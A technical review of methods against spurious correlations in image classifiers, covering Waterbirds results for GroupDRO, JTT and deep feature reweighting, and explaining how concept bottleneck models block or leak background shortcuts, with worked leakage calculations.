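# Interpretable bottlenecks and feature removal as training tools against spurious correlations

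## Shortcuts, group labels and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training examples, including accidents of how people gathered the data. Grass predicts "cow" well because most photographs of cows show grass, but a classifier that relies on it can miss a cow on a beach. Interpretable bottlenecks and feature removal are two groups of techniques for dealing with such accidental cues. A bottleneck makes the model score properties that a person can name, such as "webbed feet", and compute the label from those scores alone. Feature removal takes an unwanted cue out of the model, and a related set of methods penalises the model during training for depending on it. All of these methods need a person who can recognise the cue and judge whether it belongs to the task.

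A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated cue that the model uses; a model may ignore some spurious correlations in its training data. A *core feature* is a cue that defines the label and should still predict it when conditions change, as a cow's shape does when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applied the word "shortcut" to whole decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Standard benchmarks miss the problem because their test images come from the same source as the training images, so the cows still appear on grass.

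### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs that came with pixel-level outlines and pasting them onto scenes from a separate collection of places. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can rely on the background (the spurious cue) instead of the bird (the core feature).

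Since bird and background come from different photographs, researchers can swap one without touching the other, which makes the dataset convenient. It also makes it an easy case: there is a single planted cue, and it occupies its own part of the picture. (UrbanCars, a later benchmark, plants two.)

A *group* is the set of examples with the same label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 4,795 training images divide very unevenly among them. The last column of the table gives the accuracy Alavi (2026) measured on each group in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a network with no correction for the background.

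| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 86.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 74.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the test set, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. They then average the group accuracies, weighting each by its group's share of the training set. For this network the sum is 0.730 × 99.7 + 0.038 × 86.0 + 0.012 × 74.1 + 0.220 × 95.9, or 98.0%, even though the network misses about one in four waterbirds on land. If it missed every one of them, the average would still be 97.2%. A rule that used only the background would average 95% but score 0% on both mismatched groups.

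*Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, exposes this. Here it is 74.1%. Computing it requires knowing which group each test image belongs to, and every method below has the same requirement.

### Four methods and the labels they need

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set and uses no group labels. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that set, so misclassifying them adds little to the average error.

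Sagawa and colleagues introduced *GroupDRO* for neural networks alongside the dataset. The method minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, GroupDRO looks for the θ that makes the largest L_g(θ) as small as possible. It needs a group label on every training image. The network must also be kept from memorising its training set, as a large network can, because once the loss is near zero in every group, there is almost no loss left to reduce. With ordinary settings, both standard training and GroupDRO reached 100% accuracy on every training group, but their worst-group test accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised GroupDRO's worst-group test accuracy to 84.6%. Under the same penalty, standard training could no longer fit every group and fit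 the small group poorly, so its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3%.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is meant to work without group labels on the training images. It trains a first model for a limited time, collects the training images that model gets wrong, and trains a second model that sees those images many times over. The method relies on the first model's mistakes falling mostly on the groups that break the correlation. This held reasonably well on Waterbirds, where the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

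Liu and colleagues still used group labels to choose how long to train the first model and how heavily to repeat the examples it got wrong. Choosing these settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set gave a final worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. When they used average accuracy to choose, the result fell to 62.5%, below the 72.6% of their standard model. The labelled set can be small, since 119 validation images still gave 86.9%.

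*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a final layer that takes a learned weighted sum of the features. They train the whole network in the standard way, then replace the final layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are equally large. DFR needs group labels only for the validation data, but it uses them to fit weights, whereas JTT uses them only to choose settings.

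Alavi compared all four with the same pretrained network and optimiser. The last column below gives the share of test predictions that change when a random new land or water scene replaces the background.

| Method | Group labels needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Changed by background swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | None | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 96.5% | 86.3% | 9.6% |
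| JTT | Validation | 95.8% | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 93.8% | 92.2% | 8.4% |

These figures can be fairly compared with one another, but they don't show the methods at their best. Alavi tuned none of the baselines and trained JTT's first model for one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of the published 60, which accounts for JTT's 80.6% against the original 86.7%. Results also differ widely between papers. Standard training scored 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues, and 70.8% in a table in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026). The same table lists GroupDRO at 91.6%, five points above Alavi's figure. DFR varies little, from 92.2 to 92.9% across the three papers that report it. A new method's five-point gain over one paper's standard baseline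 on Waterbirds may therefore come from differences in training settings. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) points out, so one-point differences between the top scores deserve little trust.

The background-swap column measures *reliance*, meaning how much the output changes when a concept changes. DFR has by far the best worst-group accuracy of the four, but 8.4% of its predictions still change when the background is swapped. Alavi reduced that to 1.5% by retraining the network on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. DFR also lowers accuracy on the easy images of landbirds on land, from 99.7% to 94.2%. Similar accuracy across the groups is a good sign, but it does not show that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

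### Readout failure and representation failure

DFR works only because a network that relies on the background still learns about the bird, even when the background outweighs that information in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on their own version of the biased Waterbirds data and then testing them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, so that the network was trained on no images of waterbirds on land, it was 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%.

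The networks in that experiment had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and may have learned about birds there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on "Dominoes", images with an easy picture stacked on a harder one. The top half, the spurious cue, shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. To test whether a network had learned the core feature, they fitted a logistic regression on its final features, using group-balanced data, to predict what the bottom half showed. Blanking out the top half would have been a weak test, because an empty patch looks a little like a 1, which has few bright pixels.

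With a 95% or 99% correlation, the regression could classify the bottom halves almost as well as a network trained on them alone. With a perfect correlation, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, and the regression still recovered the digits and clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks.

Given that split, the same low score can have two causes. In a *readout failure*, the network encodes the core feature but the final layer gives it too little weight. In a *representation failure*, the network never learned the core feature well enough to use. *HSFM* (2026), which also leaves the feature extractor frozen, starts from the premise that readout failure is common. The distinction matters especially for feature removal, because deleting a shortcut can help the classifier use a core feature that the network already encodes, but it can't create a missing one.

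Alavi's experiments contain an example of each. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On cat and dog pictures carrying four artificial marks, a network trained from scratch started at 0%. Retraining its last layer on images with randomised marks brought it to 19.0%, and DFR with group labels brought it to 43.6%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Retraining the whole network gave 71.3%, about the accuracy achievable from the animals alone in that small dataset.

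*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) measured how much a network's output depends on the core half of Dominoes images, which place a digit above an ordinary photograph. It replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and recorded how far the output moved. The core half accounted for 69.9% of the total movement under standard training and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

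Chew and Wang trace the shortfall to the way many image networks average each feature over all positions in the picture just before the final layer. If a feature responds to the digit in one place and the photograph in another, averaging combines both responses into a single number, which the last layer can only scale. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained it along with the last layer, the core share rose to 95.2%. This suggests that the original network had encoded the core feature, but that no choice of final-layer weights could separate it from the shortcut.

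### Why the training data cannot identify the shortcut

It is difficult for an algorithm to find a shortcut by itself. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape separates the two classes, but so do position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training set marked position as the wrong feature, and a simple network that learned it could only guess when the objects moved.

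*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this point with an example small enough to check by hand. The data are images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green, pooled equally from two sources, and the paper compares two accounts of where the labels came from.

- Shape is the core feature. The label matches the shape 75% of the time in both sources. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, so 85% overall.
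- Colour is the core feature. The label matches the colour 85% of the time in both sources. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, so 75% overall.

Once the sources are pooled, both accounts produce the same data. Shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images, shape alone in 11.25%, colour alone in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only images and labels must therefore treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises in any such dataset where the spurious feature is related to the label.

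They also built both versions, one with shape as the core feature and one with colour, and tested on images where the spurious cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which guesses each image's source from a standard model's behaviour, scored 67.2% on the shape version and 17.8% on the colour version. Standard training scored 14.5% and 80.1%. A method that knew each image's source did reasonably well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%.

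The more predictive cue is not always the core feature. It is in Waterbirds, where the type of bird always fits the official label and the background fits it only 95% of the time. But in the version of Lin's example where shape is the core feature, colour predicts the label better. Noisy labels are enough to make a shortcut the stronger cue. Alavi describes the ambiguity for the case of one core feature and one shortcut. On images where the two cues disagree, any classifier's accuracy if the first cue is the core feature and its accuracy if the second one is must add up to 100%. For example, a classifier that labels a gull in a bamboo forest "waterbird" is right if the task is to classify birds and wrong if the task is to classify habitats.

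These methods therefore rely on information from outside the images and their class labels. GroupDRO uses the background label on each training image. JTT uses a labelled validation set and assumes that early mistakes mark the right groups. Last-layer retraining also depends on outside information. Hill and colleagues found that it gives no improvement over standard training when the held-out set has the same group balance as the training set, but a large improvement when the balance is better. Earlier work had found gains even with the same imbalance. Hill and colleagues tested whether the way features cluster during training could explain those gains, and their experiments did not support that explanation. Variants that use no group labels, such as balancing the classes, get most of their gains by indirectly improving the group balance.

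The outside information can take forms other than group labels. Lin and colleagues use facts recorded with the data, such as the time or location of an image, and Alavi uses edits known to leave the label intact. Human judgement about named concepts is another source, and it may take little effort because one decision that "bamboo forest" has no bearing on the type of bird covers every image in the set. A radiologist can make the same sort of decision about a chest drain. Somebody still has to think of the concept, a limitation that Liu and colleagues also acknowledge for methods that depend on predefined groups. The decision also helps only if the model's internal score for "bamboo forest" accurately reflects the presence of bamboo forest, and if removing that score leaves the model no other way to use the same information.

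## How a concept bottleneck works and when it blocks a shortcut

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) scores each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and predicts the label from those scores alone. Researchers tried similar models on faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed how to turn almost any modern network into a CBM. They tested CBMs on knee X-rays and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that also supplied the birds in Waterbirds.

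### The model and its training

For an image x, the model's prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). The *concept encoder* g turns the image into k scores, one per concept, and the *label head* f turns those scores into a label. In the bird model, k is 112, g is a large pretrained image network and f is a single linear layer, so anyone can look up how much each concept counts towards each species. Koh and colleagues built the bird model by resizing one layer of an existing network to 112 units and training each unit to predict one concept. Every training image therefore needs concept annotations c₁, …, c_k as well as a label y, but test images need no annotations because the model predicts their concepts.

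The label head's only input is the concept scores, so changing an image's background can change the predicted species only if it changes at least one score. The bottleneck therefore blocks the shortcut only if the scores don't depend on the background.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. L_Y is the error on the label, and L_C is the error on a concept.

- *Independent training* fits g to the concept annotations and separately fits f to predict the label from the true annotations. At test time, f has to work with g's predictions, which it never saw in training.
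- *Sequential training* fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to the mistakes g usually makes.
- *Joint training* fits both parts at once. It minimises the following sum over all training images:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the annotations lose their effect and the model becomes a standard network with one narrow layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the label error also shapes the encoder, so a concept score can come to reflect its named concept less and whatever helps predict the label more.

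A person can also correct a concept at test time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact, she can overwrite that score, and f recomputes the severity of the arthritis. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded annotations. On the X-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the best results, presumably because f had learned from true concept values. Corrections slightly increased the error in a joint model with a very small λ, whose scores no longer matched the named concepts well. Each correction fixes only one prediction, so the next image with the same artefact needs another.

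### The TravelingBirds experiment

To test whether a bottleneck protects against a misleading background, Koh and colleagues built a variant of CUB called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and put it on a new background, using a different, randomly chosen type of place for each species. In training, all robins might appear against the sky. For the test set they shuffled the pairs, so all robins might appear on grassy plains. The background therefore points to the wrong species in every test image, which makes this test harsher than Waterbirds, where half of the test images keep the usual background.

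| Model | Label error, ordinary photographs | Label error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

All three bottlenecks did worse than the standard model on ordinary photographs but 13 to 15 points better on TravelingBirds, where the training scheme made almost no difference. They still misidentified nearly half of the birds there, and their concept errors roughly doubled, from about four to about eight of the 112 concepts per image. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concepts at about one to nine, so eight errors is a lot. A model that marked every concept absent would make only about eleven errors per image.

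Some of those errors may have little to do with the planted correlation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, trained CBMs on ordinary CUB photographs, with no planted correlation, and tested them on birds with new backgrounds. The accuracy of two basic CBMs fell from 74.2% and 72.5% to 59.0% and 56.2%. Accuracy was almost the same on plain black backgrounds, at 59.1% and 56.1%, so a new scene did no more harm than removing the scene. The models may have relied on the natural surroundings, or the cut-out birds may have looked too different from the training photographs. Cai and colleagues did not include a standard network in this test, so we can't tell from it whether the bottleneck helped.

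Koh and colleagues attribute their result to species sharing concepts. A standard model can learn to predict "robin" from a sky background. But many species have black wings, and each appears in a different type of place, so no single background predicts black wings. Koh and colleagues had kept only concepts found in at least ten species, so each concept appeared against at least ten types of place. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

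Later work supports that caution. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists three ways a CBM can fail on new data: the concept scores may change when they should not, the label head may not suit the new mix of concepts, or the concept list may lack something the task needs. CBMs are not more robust in general, either. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that a CBM's final predictions were less stable than a standard model's when images were altered with random noise and by switching concepts on or off, even though its concept scores changed little. On TravelingBirds, however, *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which also models how concepts relate to one another, reports 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the best of the original CBMs.

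### Why sharing a concept gives only partial protection

A small example shows the limits of Koh's explanation. Suppose four species have the same number of training images, each species appears against its own background, and two of the species have red wings.

| Species | Background in training | Red wings |
|---|---|---|
| A | Forest | Yes |
| B | Beach | Yes |
| C | Meadow | No |
| D | Lake | No |

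A model that predicts the species directly needs only one background cue for each species, such as forest, which identifies species A without error. No single background predicts red wings that reliably. A rule that predicts red wings whenever it finds a forest misses every bird of species B and is right on only 75% of the images. Forest has a correlation of 1 with species A but only 0.58 with red wings. If m out of N species share a concept, the concept's correlation with the background of any one of them is √((N − m) / (m(N − 1))). In TravelingBirds, which has 200 species and at least ten for every concept, this correlation is at most 0.31. The wings themselves match the concept perfectly, so training should favor an encoder that uses them.

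However, "forest or beach" also matches the concept perfectly, and a network that can detect both backgrounds only has to add the two signals. The background still determines every concept, just as it determines the species, but the encoder now has to combine cues to exploit it.

The combined shortcut also causes fewer errors when the backgrounds change. Suppose the test set moves species A to one of the other three backgrounds at random. A third of the time the new background is the beach, and a model that relies on "forest or beach" still correctly predicts red wings. A model that predicted species directly from background would be wrong every time.

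The way Koh and colleagues prepared the annotations makes the shortcut easier to learn. The original annotations came from one crowdworker per photograph and were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority label for each concept. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are hidden. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can then get every concept right by recognising the species and assigning that species' labels, without examining the wings or beak. In TravelingBirds' training set, the background is enough to recognise the species.

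Saralajew and colleagues found a similar substitution within the bird. They trained a network that computes each concept score from one small, traceable patch of the image. With species-wide annotations, the patch used for a body concept was near the right part of the body in only 18% of cases. The network mostly used the head, which is a good guide to the species. With the original photograph-by-photograph annotations, the figure rose to 46%. A concept score can therefore be accurate on familiar images without depending on the part it is named after.

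The benefit of sharing also varies with the shortcut. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) describes a test on CUB birds with coloured backgrounds, where each species had its own colour in 80% of training images and 30% of test images. The standard model scored 27.7%, and the three types of CBM scored between 30.8% and 32.9%. The margins of error were two to three points, so this result is much weaker than the one on TravelingBirds.

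### Two classes instead of 200

Sharing should help less on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. A concept such as "webbed feet" is useful there because mostly waterbirds have it, but for the same reason it mostly appears on water. If the background is unrelated to the concept within each class, the correlations multiply:

corr(concept, background) = corr(concept, label) × corr(label, background)

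In the Waterbirds training set, the label and the background have a correlation of 0.87. If all waterbirds and no landbirds have a concept, that concept has the same correlation with the background, and the encoder can predict it well from the background alone. A concept equally common in both classes is uncorrelated with the background, but on its own it doesn't help predict the label.

Experiments only partly support this. In *Auxiliary Losses*, models were trained to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, using data that linked blonde hair with women. On test images with more blond men, independent and sequential CBMs scored 76.2% and 76.1%, no better than the standard model's 76.3%, while a joint CBM reached 80.1%.

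In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) trained a CBM on Waterbirds using the 112 human-annotated bird concepts. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.0%, higher than the 72.6% from standard training but lower than the 91.4% from GroupDRO. They also trained a separate classifier to tell land from water backgrounds using only the CBM's concept scores. It was right 53.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 90.1% for the same test on a standard network.

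The likely reason is that the 112 annotations describe a bird in far more detail than the label "waterbird" does. Many of them distinguish one waterbird from another, and the background can't predict those distinctions because it was chosen without regard to species within the class, so the encoder has to learn about the bird. Kim's model also passes yes-or-no concept values to the label head, which limits *leakage*, the information a concept score carries beyond the concept it is named after. A bottleneck can therefore still work with few classes, provided that the annotations include distinctions the background can't predict.

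### Bottlenecks without annotations for every image

Few datasets come with 112 annotations per photograph, and several kinds of CBM do without them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that somebody has already trained and leave it unchanged. For each concept they collect a small set of images that show it and a set that do not, which can come from a different dataset. They used 50 pairs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activations h(x) they produce in a late layer of the network. The direction vⱼ at right angles to the classifier's boundary serves as the concept direction, along which activations change when the concept is present. The score for concept j measures how far an image's activations lie along it:

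sⱼ(x) = ⟨h(x), vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖²

They then train a linear label head on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest.

Even the example images are optional if the network is CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so its representation of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept direction.

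When the concepts are too few for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear predictor that takes all of h(x) as input and makes up for what the bottleneck misses. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. However, it also lets information bypass the bottleneck, because the second predictor can use everything the original network encoded, including any background.

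*Label-free CBMs* automate the choice of concepts as well. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes a list of concepts for each class and CLIP measures how closely each training image matches each concept's text. A concept encoder then learns to reproduce those match scores, and a sparse linear head learns to predict the label from them. In VLG-CBM, a related design, an object detector draws a box around each concept it finds. The encoder can also train on the cropped boxes, which is meant to make its concepts depend less on their surroundings.

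Prototype networks need no list of words. PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, divides an image into patches and learns a set of visual prototypes, with each patch ideally matching just one. A prototype's score is its strongest match anywhere in the image. A sparse linear layer with no negative weights adds up the scores for each class. During training, the network is given two altered versions of the same image and learns to match corresponding patches to the same prototype, which encourages prototypes that stand for something recognisable.

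The prototypes have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means from the patches that match it best. Those patches can be misleading because, as Saralajew and colleagues note, a deep network's internal map of an image need not line up with the image itself. A prototype that appears to respond to a wing may therefore also depend on the area around the wing.

### When the concept list includes the background

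The 112 CUB concepts all describe birds because people wrote them for that purpose. Automatically generated lists are less selective. To collect concepts in the style of label-free CBMs, Kim and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for each class's important features, the broader category it belongs to, and things seen around it. For a gull, "beach" would be a valid answer to the last question. The 170 general-purpose concepts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for everyday images include settings such as "snow" and image qualities such as "blurriness". PIP-Net can learn a prototype for forest because patches of forest often appear in pictures of landbirds.

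Some designers deliberately include concepts for an object's surroundings. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, classify vehicles, aircraft and boats in images where a car may be only a few pixels wide. They added background concepts such as road and sea, and the surrounding road was one of the two concepts that contributed most to classifying one object as a vehicle. Relying on the road is sensible if cars will always be on roads, but it would be a shortcut if the model also had to find cars on ferries.

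A label head cannot tell these cases apart. It learns whichever weights fit the training labels, so if "forest" predicts "landbird", it will use "forest". The bottleneck then makes the shortcut visible without removing it. Kim and colleagues found an example in a task of telling can openers from letter openers, where the training pictures of can openers usually also showed a can. The two concepts that counted most towards "can opener" in a label-free CBM were "a small, handheld tool" and "a can". The model tended to misclassify can openers pictured without a can, and anyone reading the weights could see why. Its worst-group accuracy was still 82.5%, above the 68.0% published for standard training, so it evidently used other cues too.

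Kim and colleagues tried to screen out such concepts automatically. Their method has a model caption the training images, finds words in the captions strongly correlated with a class, and drops concepts similar in meaning to those words. For the two kinds of opener, it flagged "can", "person" and "opener", and removed five of 47 concepts. "Can" is the known shortcut, but "opener" is part of both class names. Correlation alone cannot distinguish shortcuts from core features, as Lin and colleagues showed with their red and green digits.

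Even leaving background concepts off the list is not enough to block the shortcut. Kim and colleagues also built a post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds from CLIP, using only the 112 bird concepts. Its average accuracy was 91.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 72.6% for standard training. A label-free CBM with 370 bird concepts reached 55.0%. A classifier given the post-hoc model's concept scores could tell land from water 72.8% of the time, though no concept mentioned either. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned from its own training pictures to associate waterbird features with the sea, and that graded scores let this information through to the label head.

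The comparison with standard training is not exact, because the CLIP-based models started from a different pretrained network. A closer comparison keeps the same list of concepts but changes the source of their values. Kim and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to label whether each of the same 112 concepts was present in each training picture, then trained a concept encoder on those yes-or-no labels. LLaVA labeled concepts as present far too often, and on average only 21% of its positive labels for a concept agreed with the human annotations. Worst-group accuracy was still 80.8%.

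## How shortcut information leaks through a concept bottleneck

A graded concept score can encode more than its concept. Kim and colleagues suspected that background information reached the label head in their CLIP-based models this way. A person would read a score of 0.83 for "grey wings" as "probably present", but the label head receives the exact number and can treat 0.83 differently from 0.97. If 0.83 occurs mostly when the bird is on land, the score indicates the background as well as the wings.

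### A perfect concept score that reveals the background

Suppose a training set contains 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds. Eighty of the waterbirds and 20 of the landbirds have grey wings. As in the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background, whatever their wing colour. The encoder classifies every bird's wing colour correctly, scoring grey wings above 0.5 and other wings below it, but the exact score also shifts with the background.

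| Wings | Background | Score for "grey wings" | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Water | 0.97 | 76 | 1 |
| Grey | Land | 0.83 | 4 | 19 |
| Other | Water | 0.17 | 19 | 4 |
| Other | Land | 0.03 | 1 | 76 |

Concept accuracy is 100%. A label head that classifies every bird scoring above 0.5 as a waterbird is right 80% of the time in all four groups. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 increases training accuracy to 87.5%, so training will favour the higher cut-off. But the head then classifies every bird on land as a landbird, and worst-group accuracy drops to 0%. A more flexible head could reach 95% training accuracy by classifying birds that score 0.97 or 0.17 as waterbirds, which means ignoring the wings and using the background.

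Joint training encourages concept scores that leak shortcut information because they reduce the label error. An encoder trained only on concepts may also produce such scores, since its training data contain fewer grey-winged birds on land than on water and it may be less certain about the ones on land.

### Measuring the leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In *interconcept leakage*, a concept's score carries more information about other concepts than the true concept does, as when the score for "grey wings" helps predict a hooked beak. In *concepts-task leakage*, the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is its score and Y is the label. The *mutual information* I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing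 A reduces uncertainty about B, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is the excess as a share of H(Y), the total uncertainty about the label:

CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))

For the 200 birds above, the calculation has four steps.

1. Half of the birds are waterbirds, so H(Y) is 1 bit.
2. Knowing the true wing colour leaves an 80–20 split between the classes. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, so I(C;Y) = 0.28.
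3. For the 154 birds that score 0.97 or 0.03, the split is 76 to 1, which leaves 0.10 bits. For the 46 that score 0.83 or 0.17, it is 19 to 4, which leaves 0.67 bits. The average is 0.77 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.67 = 0.23 bits, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 0.77.
4. CTL is (0.77 − 0.28) / 1 = 0.49.

Nearly half of the information about the label therefore passes through the score without belonging to the concept. Real scores vary continuously, so Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points.

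In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure leakage as the information the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known: I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C). For the 200 birds, this also gives 0.72 − 0.23 = 0.49 bits. To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then compare their errors. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates fell in nearly every setting as the true leakage fell. A few estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, so small values should be interpreted cautiously.

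Models with the same accuracy can differ in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on images of simple shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on concepts and labels. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model was as accurate as a label head trained on true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The only difference was that the second model was trained with a tenth of the weight on concept errors. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin-lesion images to 0.84 on the simple shapes, and was 0.72 on CUB. For an older leakage score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

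These measures are less suited to finding shortcuts, because they show how much extra information about the label a score carries, but not whether that information concerns the background or some useful feature of the bird. The result also depends on the test data. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, the encoder above would have a CTL of zero, because the background would no longer predict the label, yet a head trained on the biased data would still make the same mistakes. CTL can also miss an encoder that doesn't use the bird at all. If all waterbirds and no landbirds had grey wings, the true concept would determine the label, and no score could add information about the label. An encoder that predicted "grey wings" from the background alone would then have a CTL of zero.

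### Testing where the encoder looks

Changing parts of the image can expose that sort of substitution. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured how much a concept's score changed when they blacked out the body part it describes, and when they blacked out an unrelated part. If the encoder uses the right part of the image, the score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

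| Images and model | Change when the named part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO (everyday scenes), standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB the two changes were almost equal. In one example, hiding a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the colour from the head or body, which fits Saralajew and colleagues' finding that a network trained on species-wide annotations mostly looked at the head.

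Raman and colleagues also built images of triangles and squares in which the shape on the left does not help predict the shape on the right. All of their networks learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers searched for the pixel changes outside a shape's area that would change its score the most. In seven-layer networks, these changes moved the score by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they are worst-case changes that may never occur in practice. Covering another shape moved the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for covering the shape itself. The artificial test therefore shows that the network can react to irrelevant pixels, but the results on birds are better evidence that it does so on ordinary photographs.

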